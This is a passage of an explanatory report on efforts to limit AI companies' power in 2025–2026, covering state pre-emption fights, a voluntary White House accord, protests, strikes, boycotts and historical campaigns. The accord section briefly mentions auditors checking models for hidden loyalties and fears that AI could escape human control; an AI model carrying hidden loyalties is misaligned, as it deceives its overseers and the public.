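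Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An order can't cancel a state law, so the companies still wanted Congress to act. The White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national framework in March 2026, but Congress had not passed one by the November election, and Leading the Future was still asking for it.

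The public's side has won this fight so far, with help from state officials who wanted to keep their own powers. It also had the easier task, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Passing a law through Congress takes majorities in both chambers, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on most bills, and a president willing to sign it. These requirements slow popular limits on AI companies, but they also slow the companies when they want the law changed.

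Pre-emption would not always favour concentrated power. A strict national law could do more than California can, and small companies may find one set of rules easier to follow than 50. The danger is a ban on stronger state laws combined with a weak national law or none. The companies would then escape the legislatures that have been most willing to regulate them, and opponents would have to win in Washington to get stronger rules.

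### The accord and the next Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

An external auditor could limit power if it searched models for hidden loyalties and published what it found. However, the accord lets the companies ignore the auditor, and each company's own board would supervise the rest. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee it. This might restrain a reckless company, but it gives no protection against a president. It also brings the companies and the White House closer together without involving Congress, the courts or the states, which is a concern for anyone worried that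 a head of state could use AI to seize power.

Since the election, members of Congress have mostly made statements. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from developers. Others have called for hearings, and Bernie Sanders has called for a national ban on data centres. The members elected in November don't take their seats until January 2027. Leading the Future's spokesman has already reminded them that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

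Transparency rules for chatbots would protect users, and a ban on data centres would slow the industry, but neither deals directly with who controls powerful AI. Limits on the military's use of AI would. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the military could use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes AI regulation, thinks Republicans and Democrats might agree to limit both uses.

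Such a law would address Forethought's example of robot soldiers more directly than any of the measures above, because it would restrict what a government may do with AI, whoever supplies it. It would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

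## What have marches, strikes and boycotts achieved?

Most Americans won't vote for Congress or a president again until November 2028. Until then, people who want limits on AI companies can march, strike, resign or cancel a subscription. Any of these may bring publicity, change what a company does, or lead to a new law. Publicity is the easiest to get, but it limits power only if it leads to one of the other two.

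### Marches

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns in several countries to halt the development of more powerful AI systems. Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and it uses civil disobedience. In 2025 police arrested several people who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office.

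| Date | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day, according to organisers |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200, according to the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Between 200 and 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Between two dozen and "dozens" |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 in one report |

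These counts are rough. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* repeats the San Francisco Chronicle's figure of over 200 for the July march, while rf-news' *San Francisco* gives about 350 and Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) gives about 400. Yeni Şafak reports hundreds at the November march, while the Russian news agency TASS, quoted in Подмосковье сегодня's *Поставьте ИИ на паузу*, reports about 1,000. London's turnout may therefore have tripled since February or hardly grown.

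The July march in San Francisco was on a Saturday and the September one was on a Thursday morning, so the drop in turnout probably doesn't mean that the movement collapsed. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews) reported dozens of people at the September march, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen.

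These crowds are tiny compared with the number of people who share the marchers' view. Roughly two-thirds of American adults, about 170 million people, say AI is moving too fast. Even if 400 people marched in July, that is one in every 425,000 of them. Other causes draw far larger crowds. Peoples Dispatch reported that 7 million people protested against President Trump in October 2025 (*7 million took to the streets across United States*). In London in March 2026, police counted more than 50,000 people at a march against the far right, and organisers claimed half a million (Dnews' *Λονδίνο*).

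One explanation is that the marchers have chosen the wrong message, since many of their placards are about human extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a trial in which the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm came top with an index score of 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction the least effective, but jobs and children came top. They suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential change hard to picture, and need a story with someone to rescue.

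The LessWrong post contrasts the 300 people who marched in London with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data centre project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so a fairer comparison is the council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey. More than 300 people attended in a city of about 55,000, matching the peak of the February march in London, a city of about nine million.

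But a broader message has not yet drawn large crowds either. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched a group called Irreplaceable in August 2026, and on 20 October it held walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses. In Boston the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association spoke about screens in schools (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)), and in Colorado the speakers talked about data centres, cheating and jobs for programmers (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). If every other site drew the same number, about 1,200 people took part nationwide, which is more than at any of the marches but still very few.

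The marches have brought publicity, with newspaper reports in countries including India, Slovakia and Turkey. Their effect on companies is much harder to find. Financial Express reported in July that no company had directly answered Stop the AI Race's demand. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" in January when an interviewer raised the idea of a collective pause, but that was before any of the 2026 marches. He said it a few months after Trazzi's hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office, which Dazed covered in September 2025, and there is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

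In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) attributes the call to concern about data centres, AI's growing influence, and warnings from people inside the industry. The marches may have added a little to the general concern, but the companies had also just suffered a series of serious security incidents.

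No government has adopted the pause that the marchers want. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has made more progress with politicians through a quieter campaign. The LessWrong post credits a three-person team there with persuading more than a hundred members of Parliament from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. Britain still has no AI law, so this campaign has also mostly produced publicity, though the politicians it persuaded can vote on bills.

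Even a successful march might do little about the concentration of power. The London protesters whom Yeni Şafak interviewed feared that AI would escape human control, not that a few people would control it. The pause that Stop the AI Race proposes could still help, because it would let companies keep using existing models, and smaller developers could catch up while the leaders waited. But enforcing it would give governments much more control over AI.

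### Do protests persuade or repel onlookers?

There seems to be little or no experimental research on protests about AI, so the best evidence comes from research on protests for other causes. The social psychologists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched protests over issues such as animal rights and abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or damaged property. In five of the six experiments, their dislike of the protesters also reduced support for the cause.

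Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged disruptive activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. Moderate protests, however, struggle to get attention.

Studies of real campaigns are more encouraging. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that three YouGov surveys found no loss of support for climate policies after disruptive protests in Britain. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* tested British news articles about environmental protests and found weak effects on readers, mostly in the protesters' favour. It measured the effect of reading one article, and the researchers don't know whether such effects add up over years or fade.

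These results are compatible if people can dislike protesters without changing their minds about the cause. That seems more likely when they already have firm views, as many British people do about the climate. Many people's views on AI are weaker, so they may be easier both to win over and to put off. For now, PauseAI avoids disruption, and its main problem is that few people notice it. Stop AI runs the greater risk of backlash. But most of the public already agrees that AI is moving too fast, so a march would mainly have to get people to act on that belief.

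### Strikes

Strikers don't need to persuade the public if their employer can't work without them. About 11,500 film and television writers in the United States struck for 148 days from May to September 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a contract that stops studios from treating AI output as a writer's source material, a practice that might have let them pay less for rewrites. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they give them came from AI.

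The effect of these terms since then is hard to measure. Few disputes over them have become public, which could mean that studios comply or that violations are hard to detect. The terms also don't make studios order more scripts. The union reported that television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mostly because studios were making fewer shows.

The contract did not settle whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts. In December 2024 the union urged the studios to take legal action against technology companies that had done so, and in June 2025 Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney. In December 2025, however, Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters for its video generator. The union objected, but the contract that gave its members some control over how AI was used in their own work gave it almost no control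 over this deal and no power to veto it.

Video game performers went on strike for almost a year from July 2024, and their contract requires consent before a company makes a digital copy of a performer. In a rare example of workers using their bargaining power to protect that power, the contract also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't replace them with their copies.

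Hollywood unions have also changed the law. In September 2024, after lobbying by the actors' union, California made some contracts over digital copies of performers unenforceable. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, had less success. The legislature twice passed bills to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

Most workers have no union to strike with, and in the American private sector only about 6% of employees belong to one. Workers without a union can still protest. In Paris in February 2025, translators, screenwriters, voice actors and journalists protested that employers were forcing AI into their work without consulting the people who knew the job (Trend's *Umelá inteligencia ohrozuje ich živobytie*). Protesters can draw attention to their complaints, but they can't make an employer negotiate.

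### Employees of AI companies

Employees of AI companies are far fewer, but they have more power over those companies than any of the groups above. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were a minority, since the leading companies employ well over 10,000 people. But their letter is among the insider warnings that WKAR mentions, and the companies' leaders called for a slowdown two months later.

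These employees have leverage because few people can do their work and rivals are eager to hire them. Suppose losing one researcher costs a company $1 million, which is a cautious figure given that Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million in 2025. A ChatGPT subscriber who cancels a $20-a-month plan costs OpenAI $240 a year, so about 4,200 subscribers would have to cancel to cost it $1 million in a year. Researchers can also organise more easily than subscribers, because they number only in the thousands, know one another, and would notice if colleagues didn't join in. They can also see things outsiders can't, such as how the company uses its unreleased models.

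Google employees used their leverage to change the company's conduct in 2018, but the change didn't last. About 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

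Employees don't always use their leverage to limit power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Only the board had the formal power to dismiss him, and most of the members who had voted to do so lost their seats. Many employees owned equity whose value depended on the company's growth, so their interests were closer to Altman's than to the public's.

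At the September march in San Francisco, protesters called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. If many left at once, they could slow a company down. If only the most worried left, the company could replace them with people who worried less, and it would lose the staff most likely to object to a dangerous order or report it. People who want help from inside these companies may do better to ask employees to stay and make joint demands.

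Employees have a less direct influence on the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. California's SB 53, which protects some employees who raise concerns, became law 15 months later. Its sponsor had already put similar protections in an earlier bill, so the law can't be credited to the letter alone.

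### Boycotts

In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT. Dozens of young activists started it in late January, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. By mid-February about 17,000 people had signed up on its website (Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*). The campaign later claimed 700,000 pledges, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* says nobody could independently verify that figure.

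Support for the QuitGPT boycott surged most after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons broke down and OpenAI signed its own contract within hours. By early March, QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million supporters, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). That total included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post about the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

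The campaign had no visible effect on the total number of users. In June the research firm Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly app users, faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). That month ChatGPT's market share also fell below 50% for the first time, with many consumers choosing Google's Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). QuitGPT had recommended Gemini as an alternative, so the campaign may have contributed. But Google puts Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, which probably explains much more of the change.

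The boycott may have helped to change one company's conduct. Within days of the Pentagon deal, Altman said that OpenAI had rushed it, and the company agreed with the Pentagon to add wording against domestic surveillance of Americans, though the contract stayed in place. Some OpenAI staff had also objected, so the boycott wasn't the only pressure on the company. Meanwhile, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store. This rewarded Anthropic for refusing to give a government something that could help it concentrate power, and rival companies will have noticed.

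Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, thinks a small wave of cancellations rarely changes what a company does, but a large one can put pressure on it. Even a large wave would mostly move customers between a few big companies. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini weakens OpenAI and strengthens another of the three leading developers. That helps stop any one of them from dominating, but it doesn't reduce the power they hold together.

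People could also use less AI. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% said they deliberately limited their use (King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*). But they did so mainly because of concerns about privacy and security, and no campaign had asked them to. A company can't tell whether customers are using its product less in protest or because they are less interested, so it doesn't know what to change to win them back.

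### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, held the event. Common Dreams reported that Sanders said "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made almost all the decisions about AI to gain more wealth and power. Bannon said that the leaders of AI companies had money and power but not the public's trust.

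Sanders and Bannon agreed about who has too much power, but WKAR found little sign that they agreed on how to regulate it. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted to stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. These plans are hard to combine, because a treaty would need China's cooperation and some way for each side to check on the other.

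They also distrust different institutions. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist shares Sanders's alarm about unaccountable technology executives but is reluctant to call for new regulation, because he believes sweeping government intervention usually makes things worse. He would probably be more alarmed by Sanders's plan to put half of the AI companies' stock in a public fund than he is by the companies.

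A left-right alliance works best when it only has to stop something. Demand Progress (2025), a left-leaning campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and says it got more than 100,000 people to contact Congress. Republican governors opposed the ban for their own reasons. The Senate removed it in July 2025. The two sides didn't have to agree on how states should regulate AI.

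The Assembly has so far brought mainly publicity. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*), but she was already a prominent critic of large technology companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said a few days earlier that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and that companies should police their own safety.

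The alliance might most easily agree on rules that bind companies and the government equally, such as the limit on mass surveillance that the Cato Institute thinks both parties might accept. The left could support it because it restricts companies, and the right because it restricts the state. But it would also restrict Trump, and Bannon's supporters may be less keen on limiting a president they voted for.

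## What do earlier campaigns over technology and private power show?

The protests over AI are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. Older campaigns against powerful companies or frightening technologies have had time to win or lose, and historians and political scientists have argued about why. Most of these campaigns tried to stop people from using a technology. Of the five cases here, only the American campaign against railways and trusts was mainly about the power of the owners, and it took about forty years.

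### Railways and trusts

In the 1870s many farmers in the American Midwest could ship their grain on only one railway. That railway might charge more to carry a load fifty miles than two hundred, because other railways competed for the longer journey. Farmers could see this on their freight bills, and they already had an organisation, the Grange. It began in 1867 as a social and educational society and had about 850,000 members by 1875. Many had joined for the social life or the cheap supplies, much as Olson's theory would predict.

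Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control railway rates. The Supreme Court upheld state regulation in 1877, but by 1878 the railways had persuaded three of the four states to repeal or weaken their laws. In 1886 the Court ruled that a state couldn't regulate journeys that crossed its borders. Congress then created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to supervise railways. In 1890, with one senator opposed, it passed the Sherman Act, which banned monopolising a trade or conspiring to restrain it.

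For more than a decade these laws did little. The Supreme Court decided in 1895 that the Sherman Act didn't apply to a company that controlled about 98% of American sugar refining, and in 1897 that the Commission couldn't set rates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, had already advised a railway president not to seek the Commission's abolition. The Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, but its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Meanwhile, judges applied the Sherman Act to union strikes and boycotts.

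Farmers also formed a party, the Populists, which wanted the government to own the railways. Its presidential candidate won more than a million votes in 1892, about 8.5% of the total. In 1896 the party backed the Democrat William Jennings Bryan, lost with him, and faded. City reformers, the Progressives, took over the cause. From 1902 to 1904 the journalist Ida Tarbell published a history of Standard Oil in a magazine, describing how John D. Rockefeller's company had used secret railway discounts to ruin competitors. In 1906 Congress let the Commission set maximum railway rates, and the government sued Standard Oil. The Supreme Court broke the company into 34 parts in 1911.

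Rockefeller became richer after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil because he owned shares in the new companies and their price rose. Standard Oil's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to about 65% before the breakup, largely because rivals had grown up around new oil fields. But the Sherman Act, the law used to break up the company, is still in use. In 2024 a federal judge ruled under it that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, though he later declined to make Google sell its browser.

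Scholars disagree about whose victory this was. The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders, in *Roots of Reform* (1999), credited farmers with much of the new federal regulation. The historian Gabriel Kolko had argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway executives wanted it, to end costly rate wars. Both may be right if farmers forced Congress to act and the railways then shaped what it did. Some people similarly suspect that AI safety laws endorsed by leading AI companies serve those companies' interests.

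The farmers were partly wrong about the cause of their troubles. Railway rates fell about as fast as crop prices over these decades, and crop prices fell for other reasons, including more wheat on the world market. But the farmers were right that a company they couldn't avoid was setting its own terms, and the laws eventually dealt with that.

### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, thought peace groups needed a demand most people would accept. In April 1980 she and several such groups published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on the proposal approved it, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that these included 30 of the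 33 towns that had backed Ronald Reagan for president.

Reagan then began a large arms build-up, and some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. David Cortright, a peace scholar and campaigner writing for the Kroc Institute (2025), puts the total vote at more than 18 million, with 60% in favour. That is nearly 70 times the vote on the data centre measures of November 2026, but the freeze votes were only advisory, while most of the data centre measures changed the law.

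The public understood the danger and the proposed remedy, at least in outline. Some people supported a nuclear freeze without having followed the campaign. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze and 43% hadn't heard of the movement.

The White House fought back against the freeze campaign. Reagan said foreign agents had helped start it, a claim the FBI's own report did not support. Maar found internal memos in which Reagan's staff recommended adopting the freeze's language to win over its supporters. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, which offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in May, but it was non-binding and let the American and Soviet governments decide when and how to begin. A week later Congress authorised money for a new missile, the MX. The Senate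 rejected the resolution, Reagan won 49 states in 1984, and the movement shrank.

No freeze happened, but the arms race slowed. A 1987 treaty abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles on land, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons. President George H. W. Bush credited military strength and said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Mikhail Gorbachev and other Soviet leaders denied that American arms had intimidated them, though they had an obvious reason to deny it. The timing is better evidence of the freeze campaign's influence. Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution and three years before Gorbachev took power.

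Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, analysed American decisions across the Cold War and found that protest was a significant reason the United States was willing to seek strategic arms talks. *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of a book by William Knoblauch, describes a middle view in which activists influenced the Reagan administration but did not force it to act. The movement probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but the treaties also depended on Gorbachev. Some of the scholars who credit the campaign were campaigners themselves, so they may somewhat overstate its influence.

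Meyer (2012), in *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?*, calls the outcome of the freeze campaign both less and more than most activists had imagined. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the terms of later arms cuts supported American military superiority, which the marchers had not asked for. An American president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, because the freeze concerned the number of weapons, not who commanded them.

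### Genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetic modification (GM) in Europe did win something close to a halt. *Go Mobilize*, by the AI safety researcher Charlie Harrison, examines how they did it, drawing on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. In the mid-1980s most Europeans hardly knew what GM was, and governments largely ignored the activists who objected to it. GM crops began to arrive in March 1996, the same month the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people.

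Mad cow disease, though unrelated to genetic modification, gave people a reason to doubt officials who called food safe. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Few people understood the science. In European surveys of the period, only about a third correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do.

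Environmental and consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations campaigned together against GM crops. Harrison found no European march against the crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups staged stunts, blocked ships and destroyed crops in trial fields, and the number of field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Campaigners also pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999.

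European campaigners against genetically modified crops had help from Green parties and other sympathetic politicians who held office in several countries. They could also apply pressure in many places. Individual countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five governments refused to accept any more crops, which stopped new approvals for several years.

American opponents had no equivalent. Federal agencies decided for the whole country, no party in government took up the cause, and farmers adopted the seeds so quickly that about half the soybean crop was modified by 1999. Those farmers had a reason to defend the technology. The opponents' best result came in 2004, when Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, shelved a modified wheat. Many North American growers feared that European and Japanese buyers would refuse it, so the European campaign had some effect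 in the United States too.

The campaign against GM crops changed what European farmers planted. By 2018, farmers were growing roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed animals. The campaign also did not stop the seed industry from becoming more concentrated when Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018.

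The European campaign against GM foods may also have blocked something useful. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Europeans' success in stopping a powerful industry doesn't show that they could judge when to stop one.

### The copyright bills

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), two American bills of 2011, would have let the government obtain court orders to cut foreign piracy sites off from search engines, payments and advertising. Film and music companies wanted the bills, and a Senate committee had approved PIPA unanimously. Critics thought the bills would make websites censor their users.

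On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for 24 hours to protest two US anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA. More than 8 million readers used the site to look up their representatives' contact details. Google covered its logo and said that about 7 million people had signed its petition. More than a dozen senators came out against PIPA. Within two days congressional leaders postponed both bills, and neither was brought back.

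The opposition began outside the technology firms. Yochai Benkler and colleagues at Harvard University mapped nearly 10,000 online stories about the bills and an earlier version from 2010, and found that specialist news sites and campaign groups did much of the early work. But no campaign group could have put a protest on the Google home page. Visitors needed only a minute to act, and they could see on the screen what losing a website would be like.

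The protesters stopped a law from passing but gained no new power over anyone. On 19 January, the day after the blackout, the American government shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload using laws it already had. Large technology firms also backed a day of action in July 2017 to save net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. That December the Federal Communications Commission, whose members do not have to face voters as members of Congress do, repealed the rule by three votes to two.

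### The Luddites

In 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began to break knitting frames at night in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters had used such frames for two centuries, but they objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut pay. In 1812 workers in Yorkshire and Lancashire attacked shearing frames and power looms, which threatened to replace them. These workers understood what the machines did and who gained from them.

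They also tried legal means. In 1812 the knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected even a weakened bill. Unions were illegal, and hardly any of these workers could vote. The poet Lord Byron spoke up for them in the Lords, but few other members supported them.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites. The historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out that this was more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. After Luddites killed a mill owner, the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking could work as a form of wage bargaining, and some Nottingham employers did raise pay for a time. But the number of power looms in Britain grew from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

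### Which conditions hold for AI

| Campaign | Visible harm | Elite allies | Point where a veto was possible | Years needed | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways and trusts | Yes, on freight bills | Merchants, small oil producers, later a president | Weak, because courts limited state laws | About 40 | A regulator, antitrust law, Standard Oil split up |
| Nuclear freeze | None recent, but widespread fear | Senators, bishops, the Democratic Party | None, because the votes were advisory | 2 for softer words, almost 8 for a treaty | Arms cuts, of disputed cause |
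| GM crops in Europe | None proven | Green parties, then supermarkets | Yes, national governments | About 3 | Very few GM crops grown |
| SOPA and PIPA | None yet, but easy to picture | Technology firms | Yes, Congress | Less than 2 | Both bills dropped |
| Luddites | Yes, in wages and jobs | Almost none | None | Defeated in about 2 | None that they wanted |

Understanding does not predict victory in these cases. The Luddites probably knew most about the technology they opposed and lost most completely, while Europeans knew little about genes and won. This counts against the view that the public's main problem is ignorance. Access to an elected body with the power to refuse seems to have mattered more, since the two quick wins came where campaigners had it.

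AI offers such places in some areas but not others. Councils can refuse data centres and competition authorities can challenge mergers, but nobody outside can veto a confidential contract. Harrison doubts that American states could push one another towards stricter rules, as European countries did over crops, because a company can move its training elsewhere and users can get round a ban. A ban on AI software is harder to enforce than a ban on growing maize. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400%.

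Political allies are now easier to find. In 2023 *Go Mobilize* named the lack of sympathetic politicians in power as the main obstacle to a pause. By November 2026 Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren supported one, though neither had the power to enact it. But the technology firms that helped to beat SOPA are now mostly on the other side.

Harrison was also encouraged because he thought AI companies were spending less on lobbying than American biotech firms had, but that argument is weaker now. The biotech firms spent more than $140 million between 1998 and 2003, or about $47 million every two years, not adjusted for inflation. Leading the Future spent more than that two-year figure on the 2026 midterms alone, without counting the industry's ordinary lobbying.

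NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) argues that the movement lacks a visible harm, because AI's risks feel abstract or distant and automation happens gradually. Meyer similarly argues that most people ignore nuclear weapons most of the time because the danger is so far from daily life. Many Americans have since seen a harm from AI in their electricity bills, but that harm is not about who controls AI. The example of mad cow disease suggests that the event that turns people against AI may also have little to do with power. NationofChange argues that such shocks mostly strengthen movements that already exist.

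### What AI safety writers have concluded

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that societies almost never hold back technologies with uses throughout the economy. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan closed itself off for centuries, but both gave way. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, accepts that powerful technologies may always spread eventually, but argues that a delay of a few years could still matter. He also disputes Suleyman's comparisons. He says individual inventors developed electricity and the telephone, while a handful of rich companies build the strongest AI, so campaigners know which companies to target.

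Harrison looked instead for technologies that had similar commercial or military backing and had drawn protests. For each, he estimated how much the protests had raised the chance of the outcome.

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops | 30–50 |
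| Reagan's shift towards the freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs | 1–10 |

For example, if Europe would have had a 40% chance of halting GM crops without protest, the estimate implies a 70% to 90% chance with it. These are Harrison's own judgements after two to four hours' reading on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. Even so, it is plausible that the numbers are highest where one government or university could decide, and that international agreements are near the bottom. A worldwide pause on AI would need such an agreement.

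*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, concentrates on governments and diplomats. It describes how ambitious early plans to control atomic energy failed, including a 1946 American proposal for international ownership, but concludes that new technologies can briefly make such plans politically possible. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that campaigners must be organised before the opportunity comes. The freeze supports this, since established peace groups published and spread Forsberg's call.

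In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that safety advocates would not be able to control the movement they built. The nuclear freeze campaign also gives him some support. Politicians used its popularity, weakened its resolution and voted for new missiles. His objection applies most to specialists who want one precise policy, and less to people who mainly want the public to keep a say.

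*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that a smooth transition to a society where people have lost their influence is unlikely, because periods of disruptive technology have repeatedly produced organised resistance. The Luddites organised such resistance, but they lost. The paper also describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of people who would depend on the new order and defend it, as American farmers came to defend GM seed.

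These five famous cases are a biased sample, so we cannot calculate a success rate from them. Harrison searched for cases in which protest might have worked and set aside others, such as an American supersonic airliner cancelled in 1971 mainly for technical and financial reasons. Historians write about campaigns that became large or won, and groups that gave up early leave few records. Amenta et al. (2010) reviewed research on political movements and reported that most studies found the largest ones influential, but that the research had not addressed how much movements matter overall.

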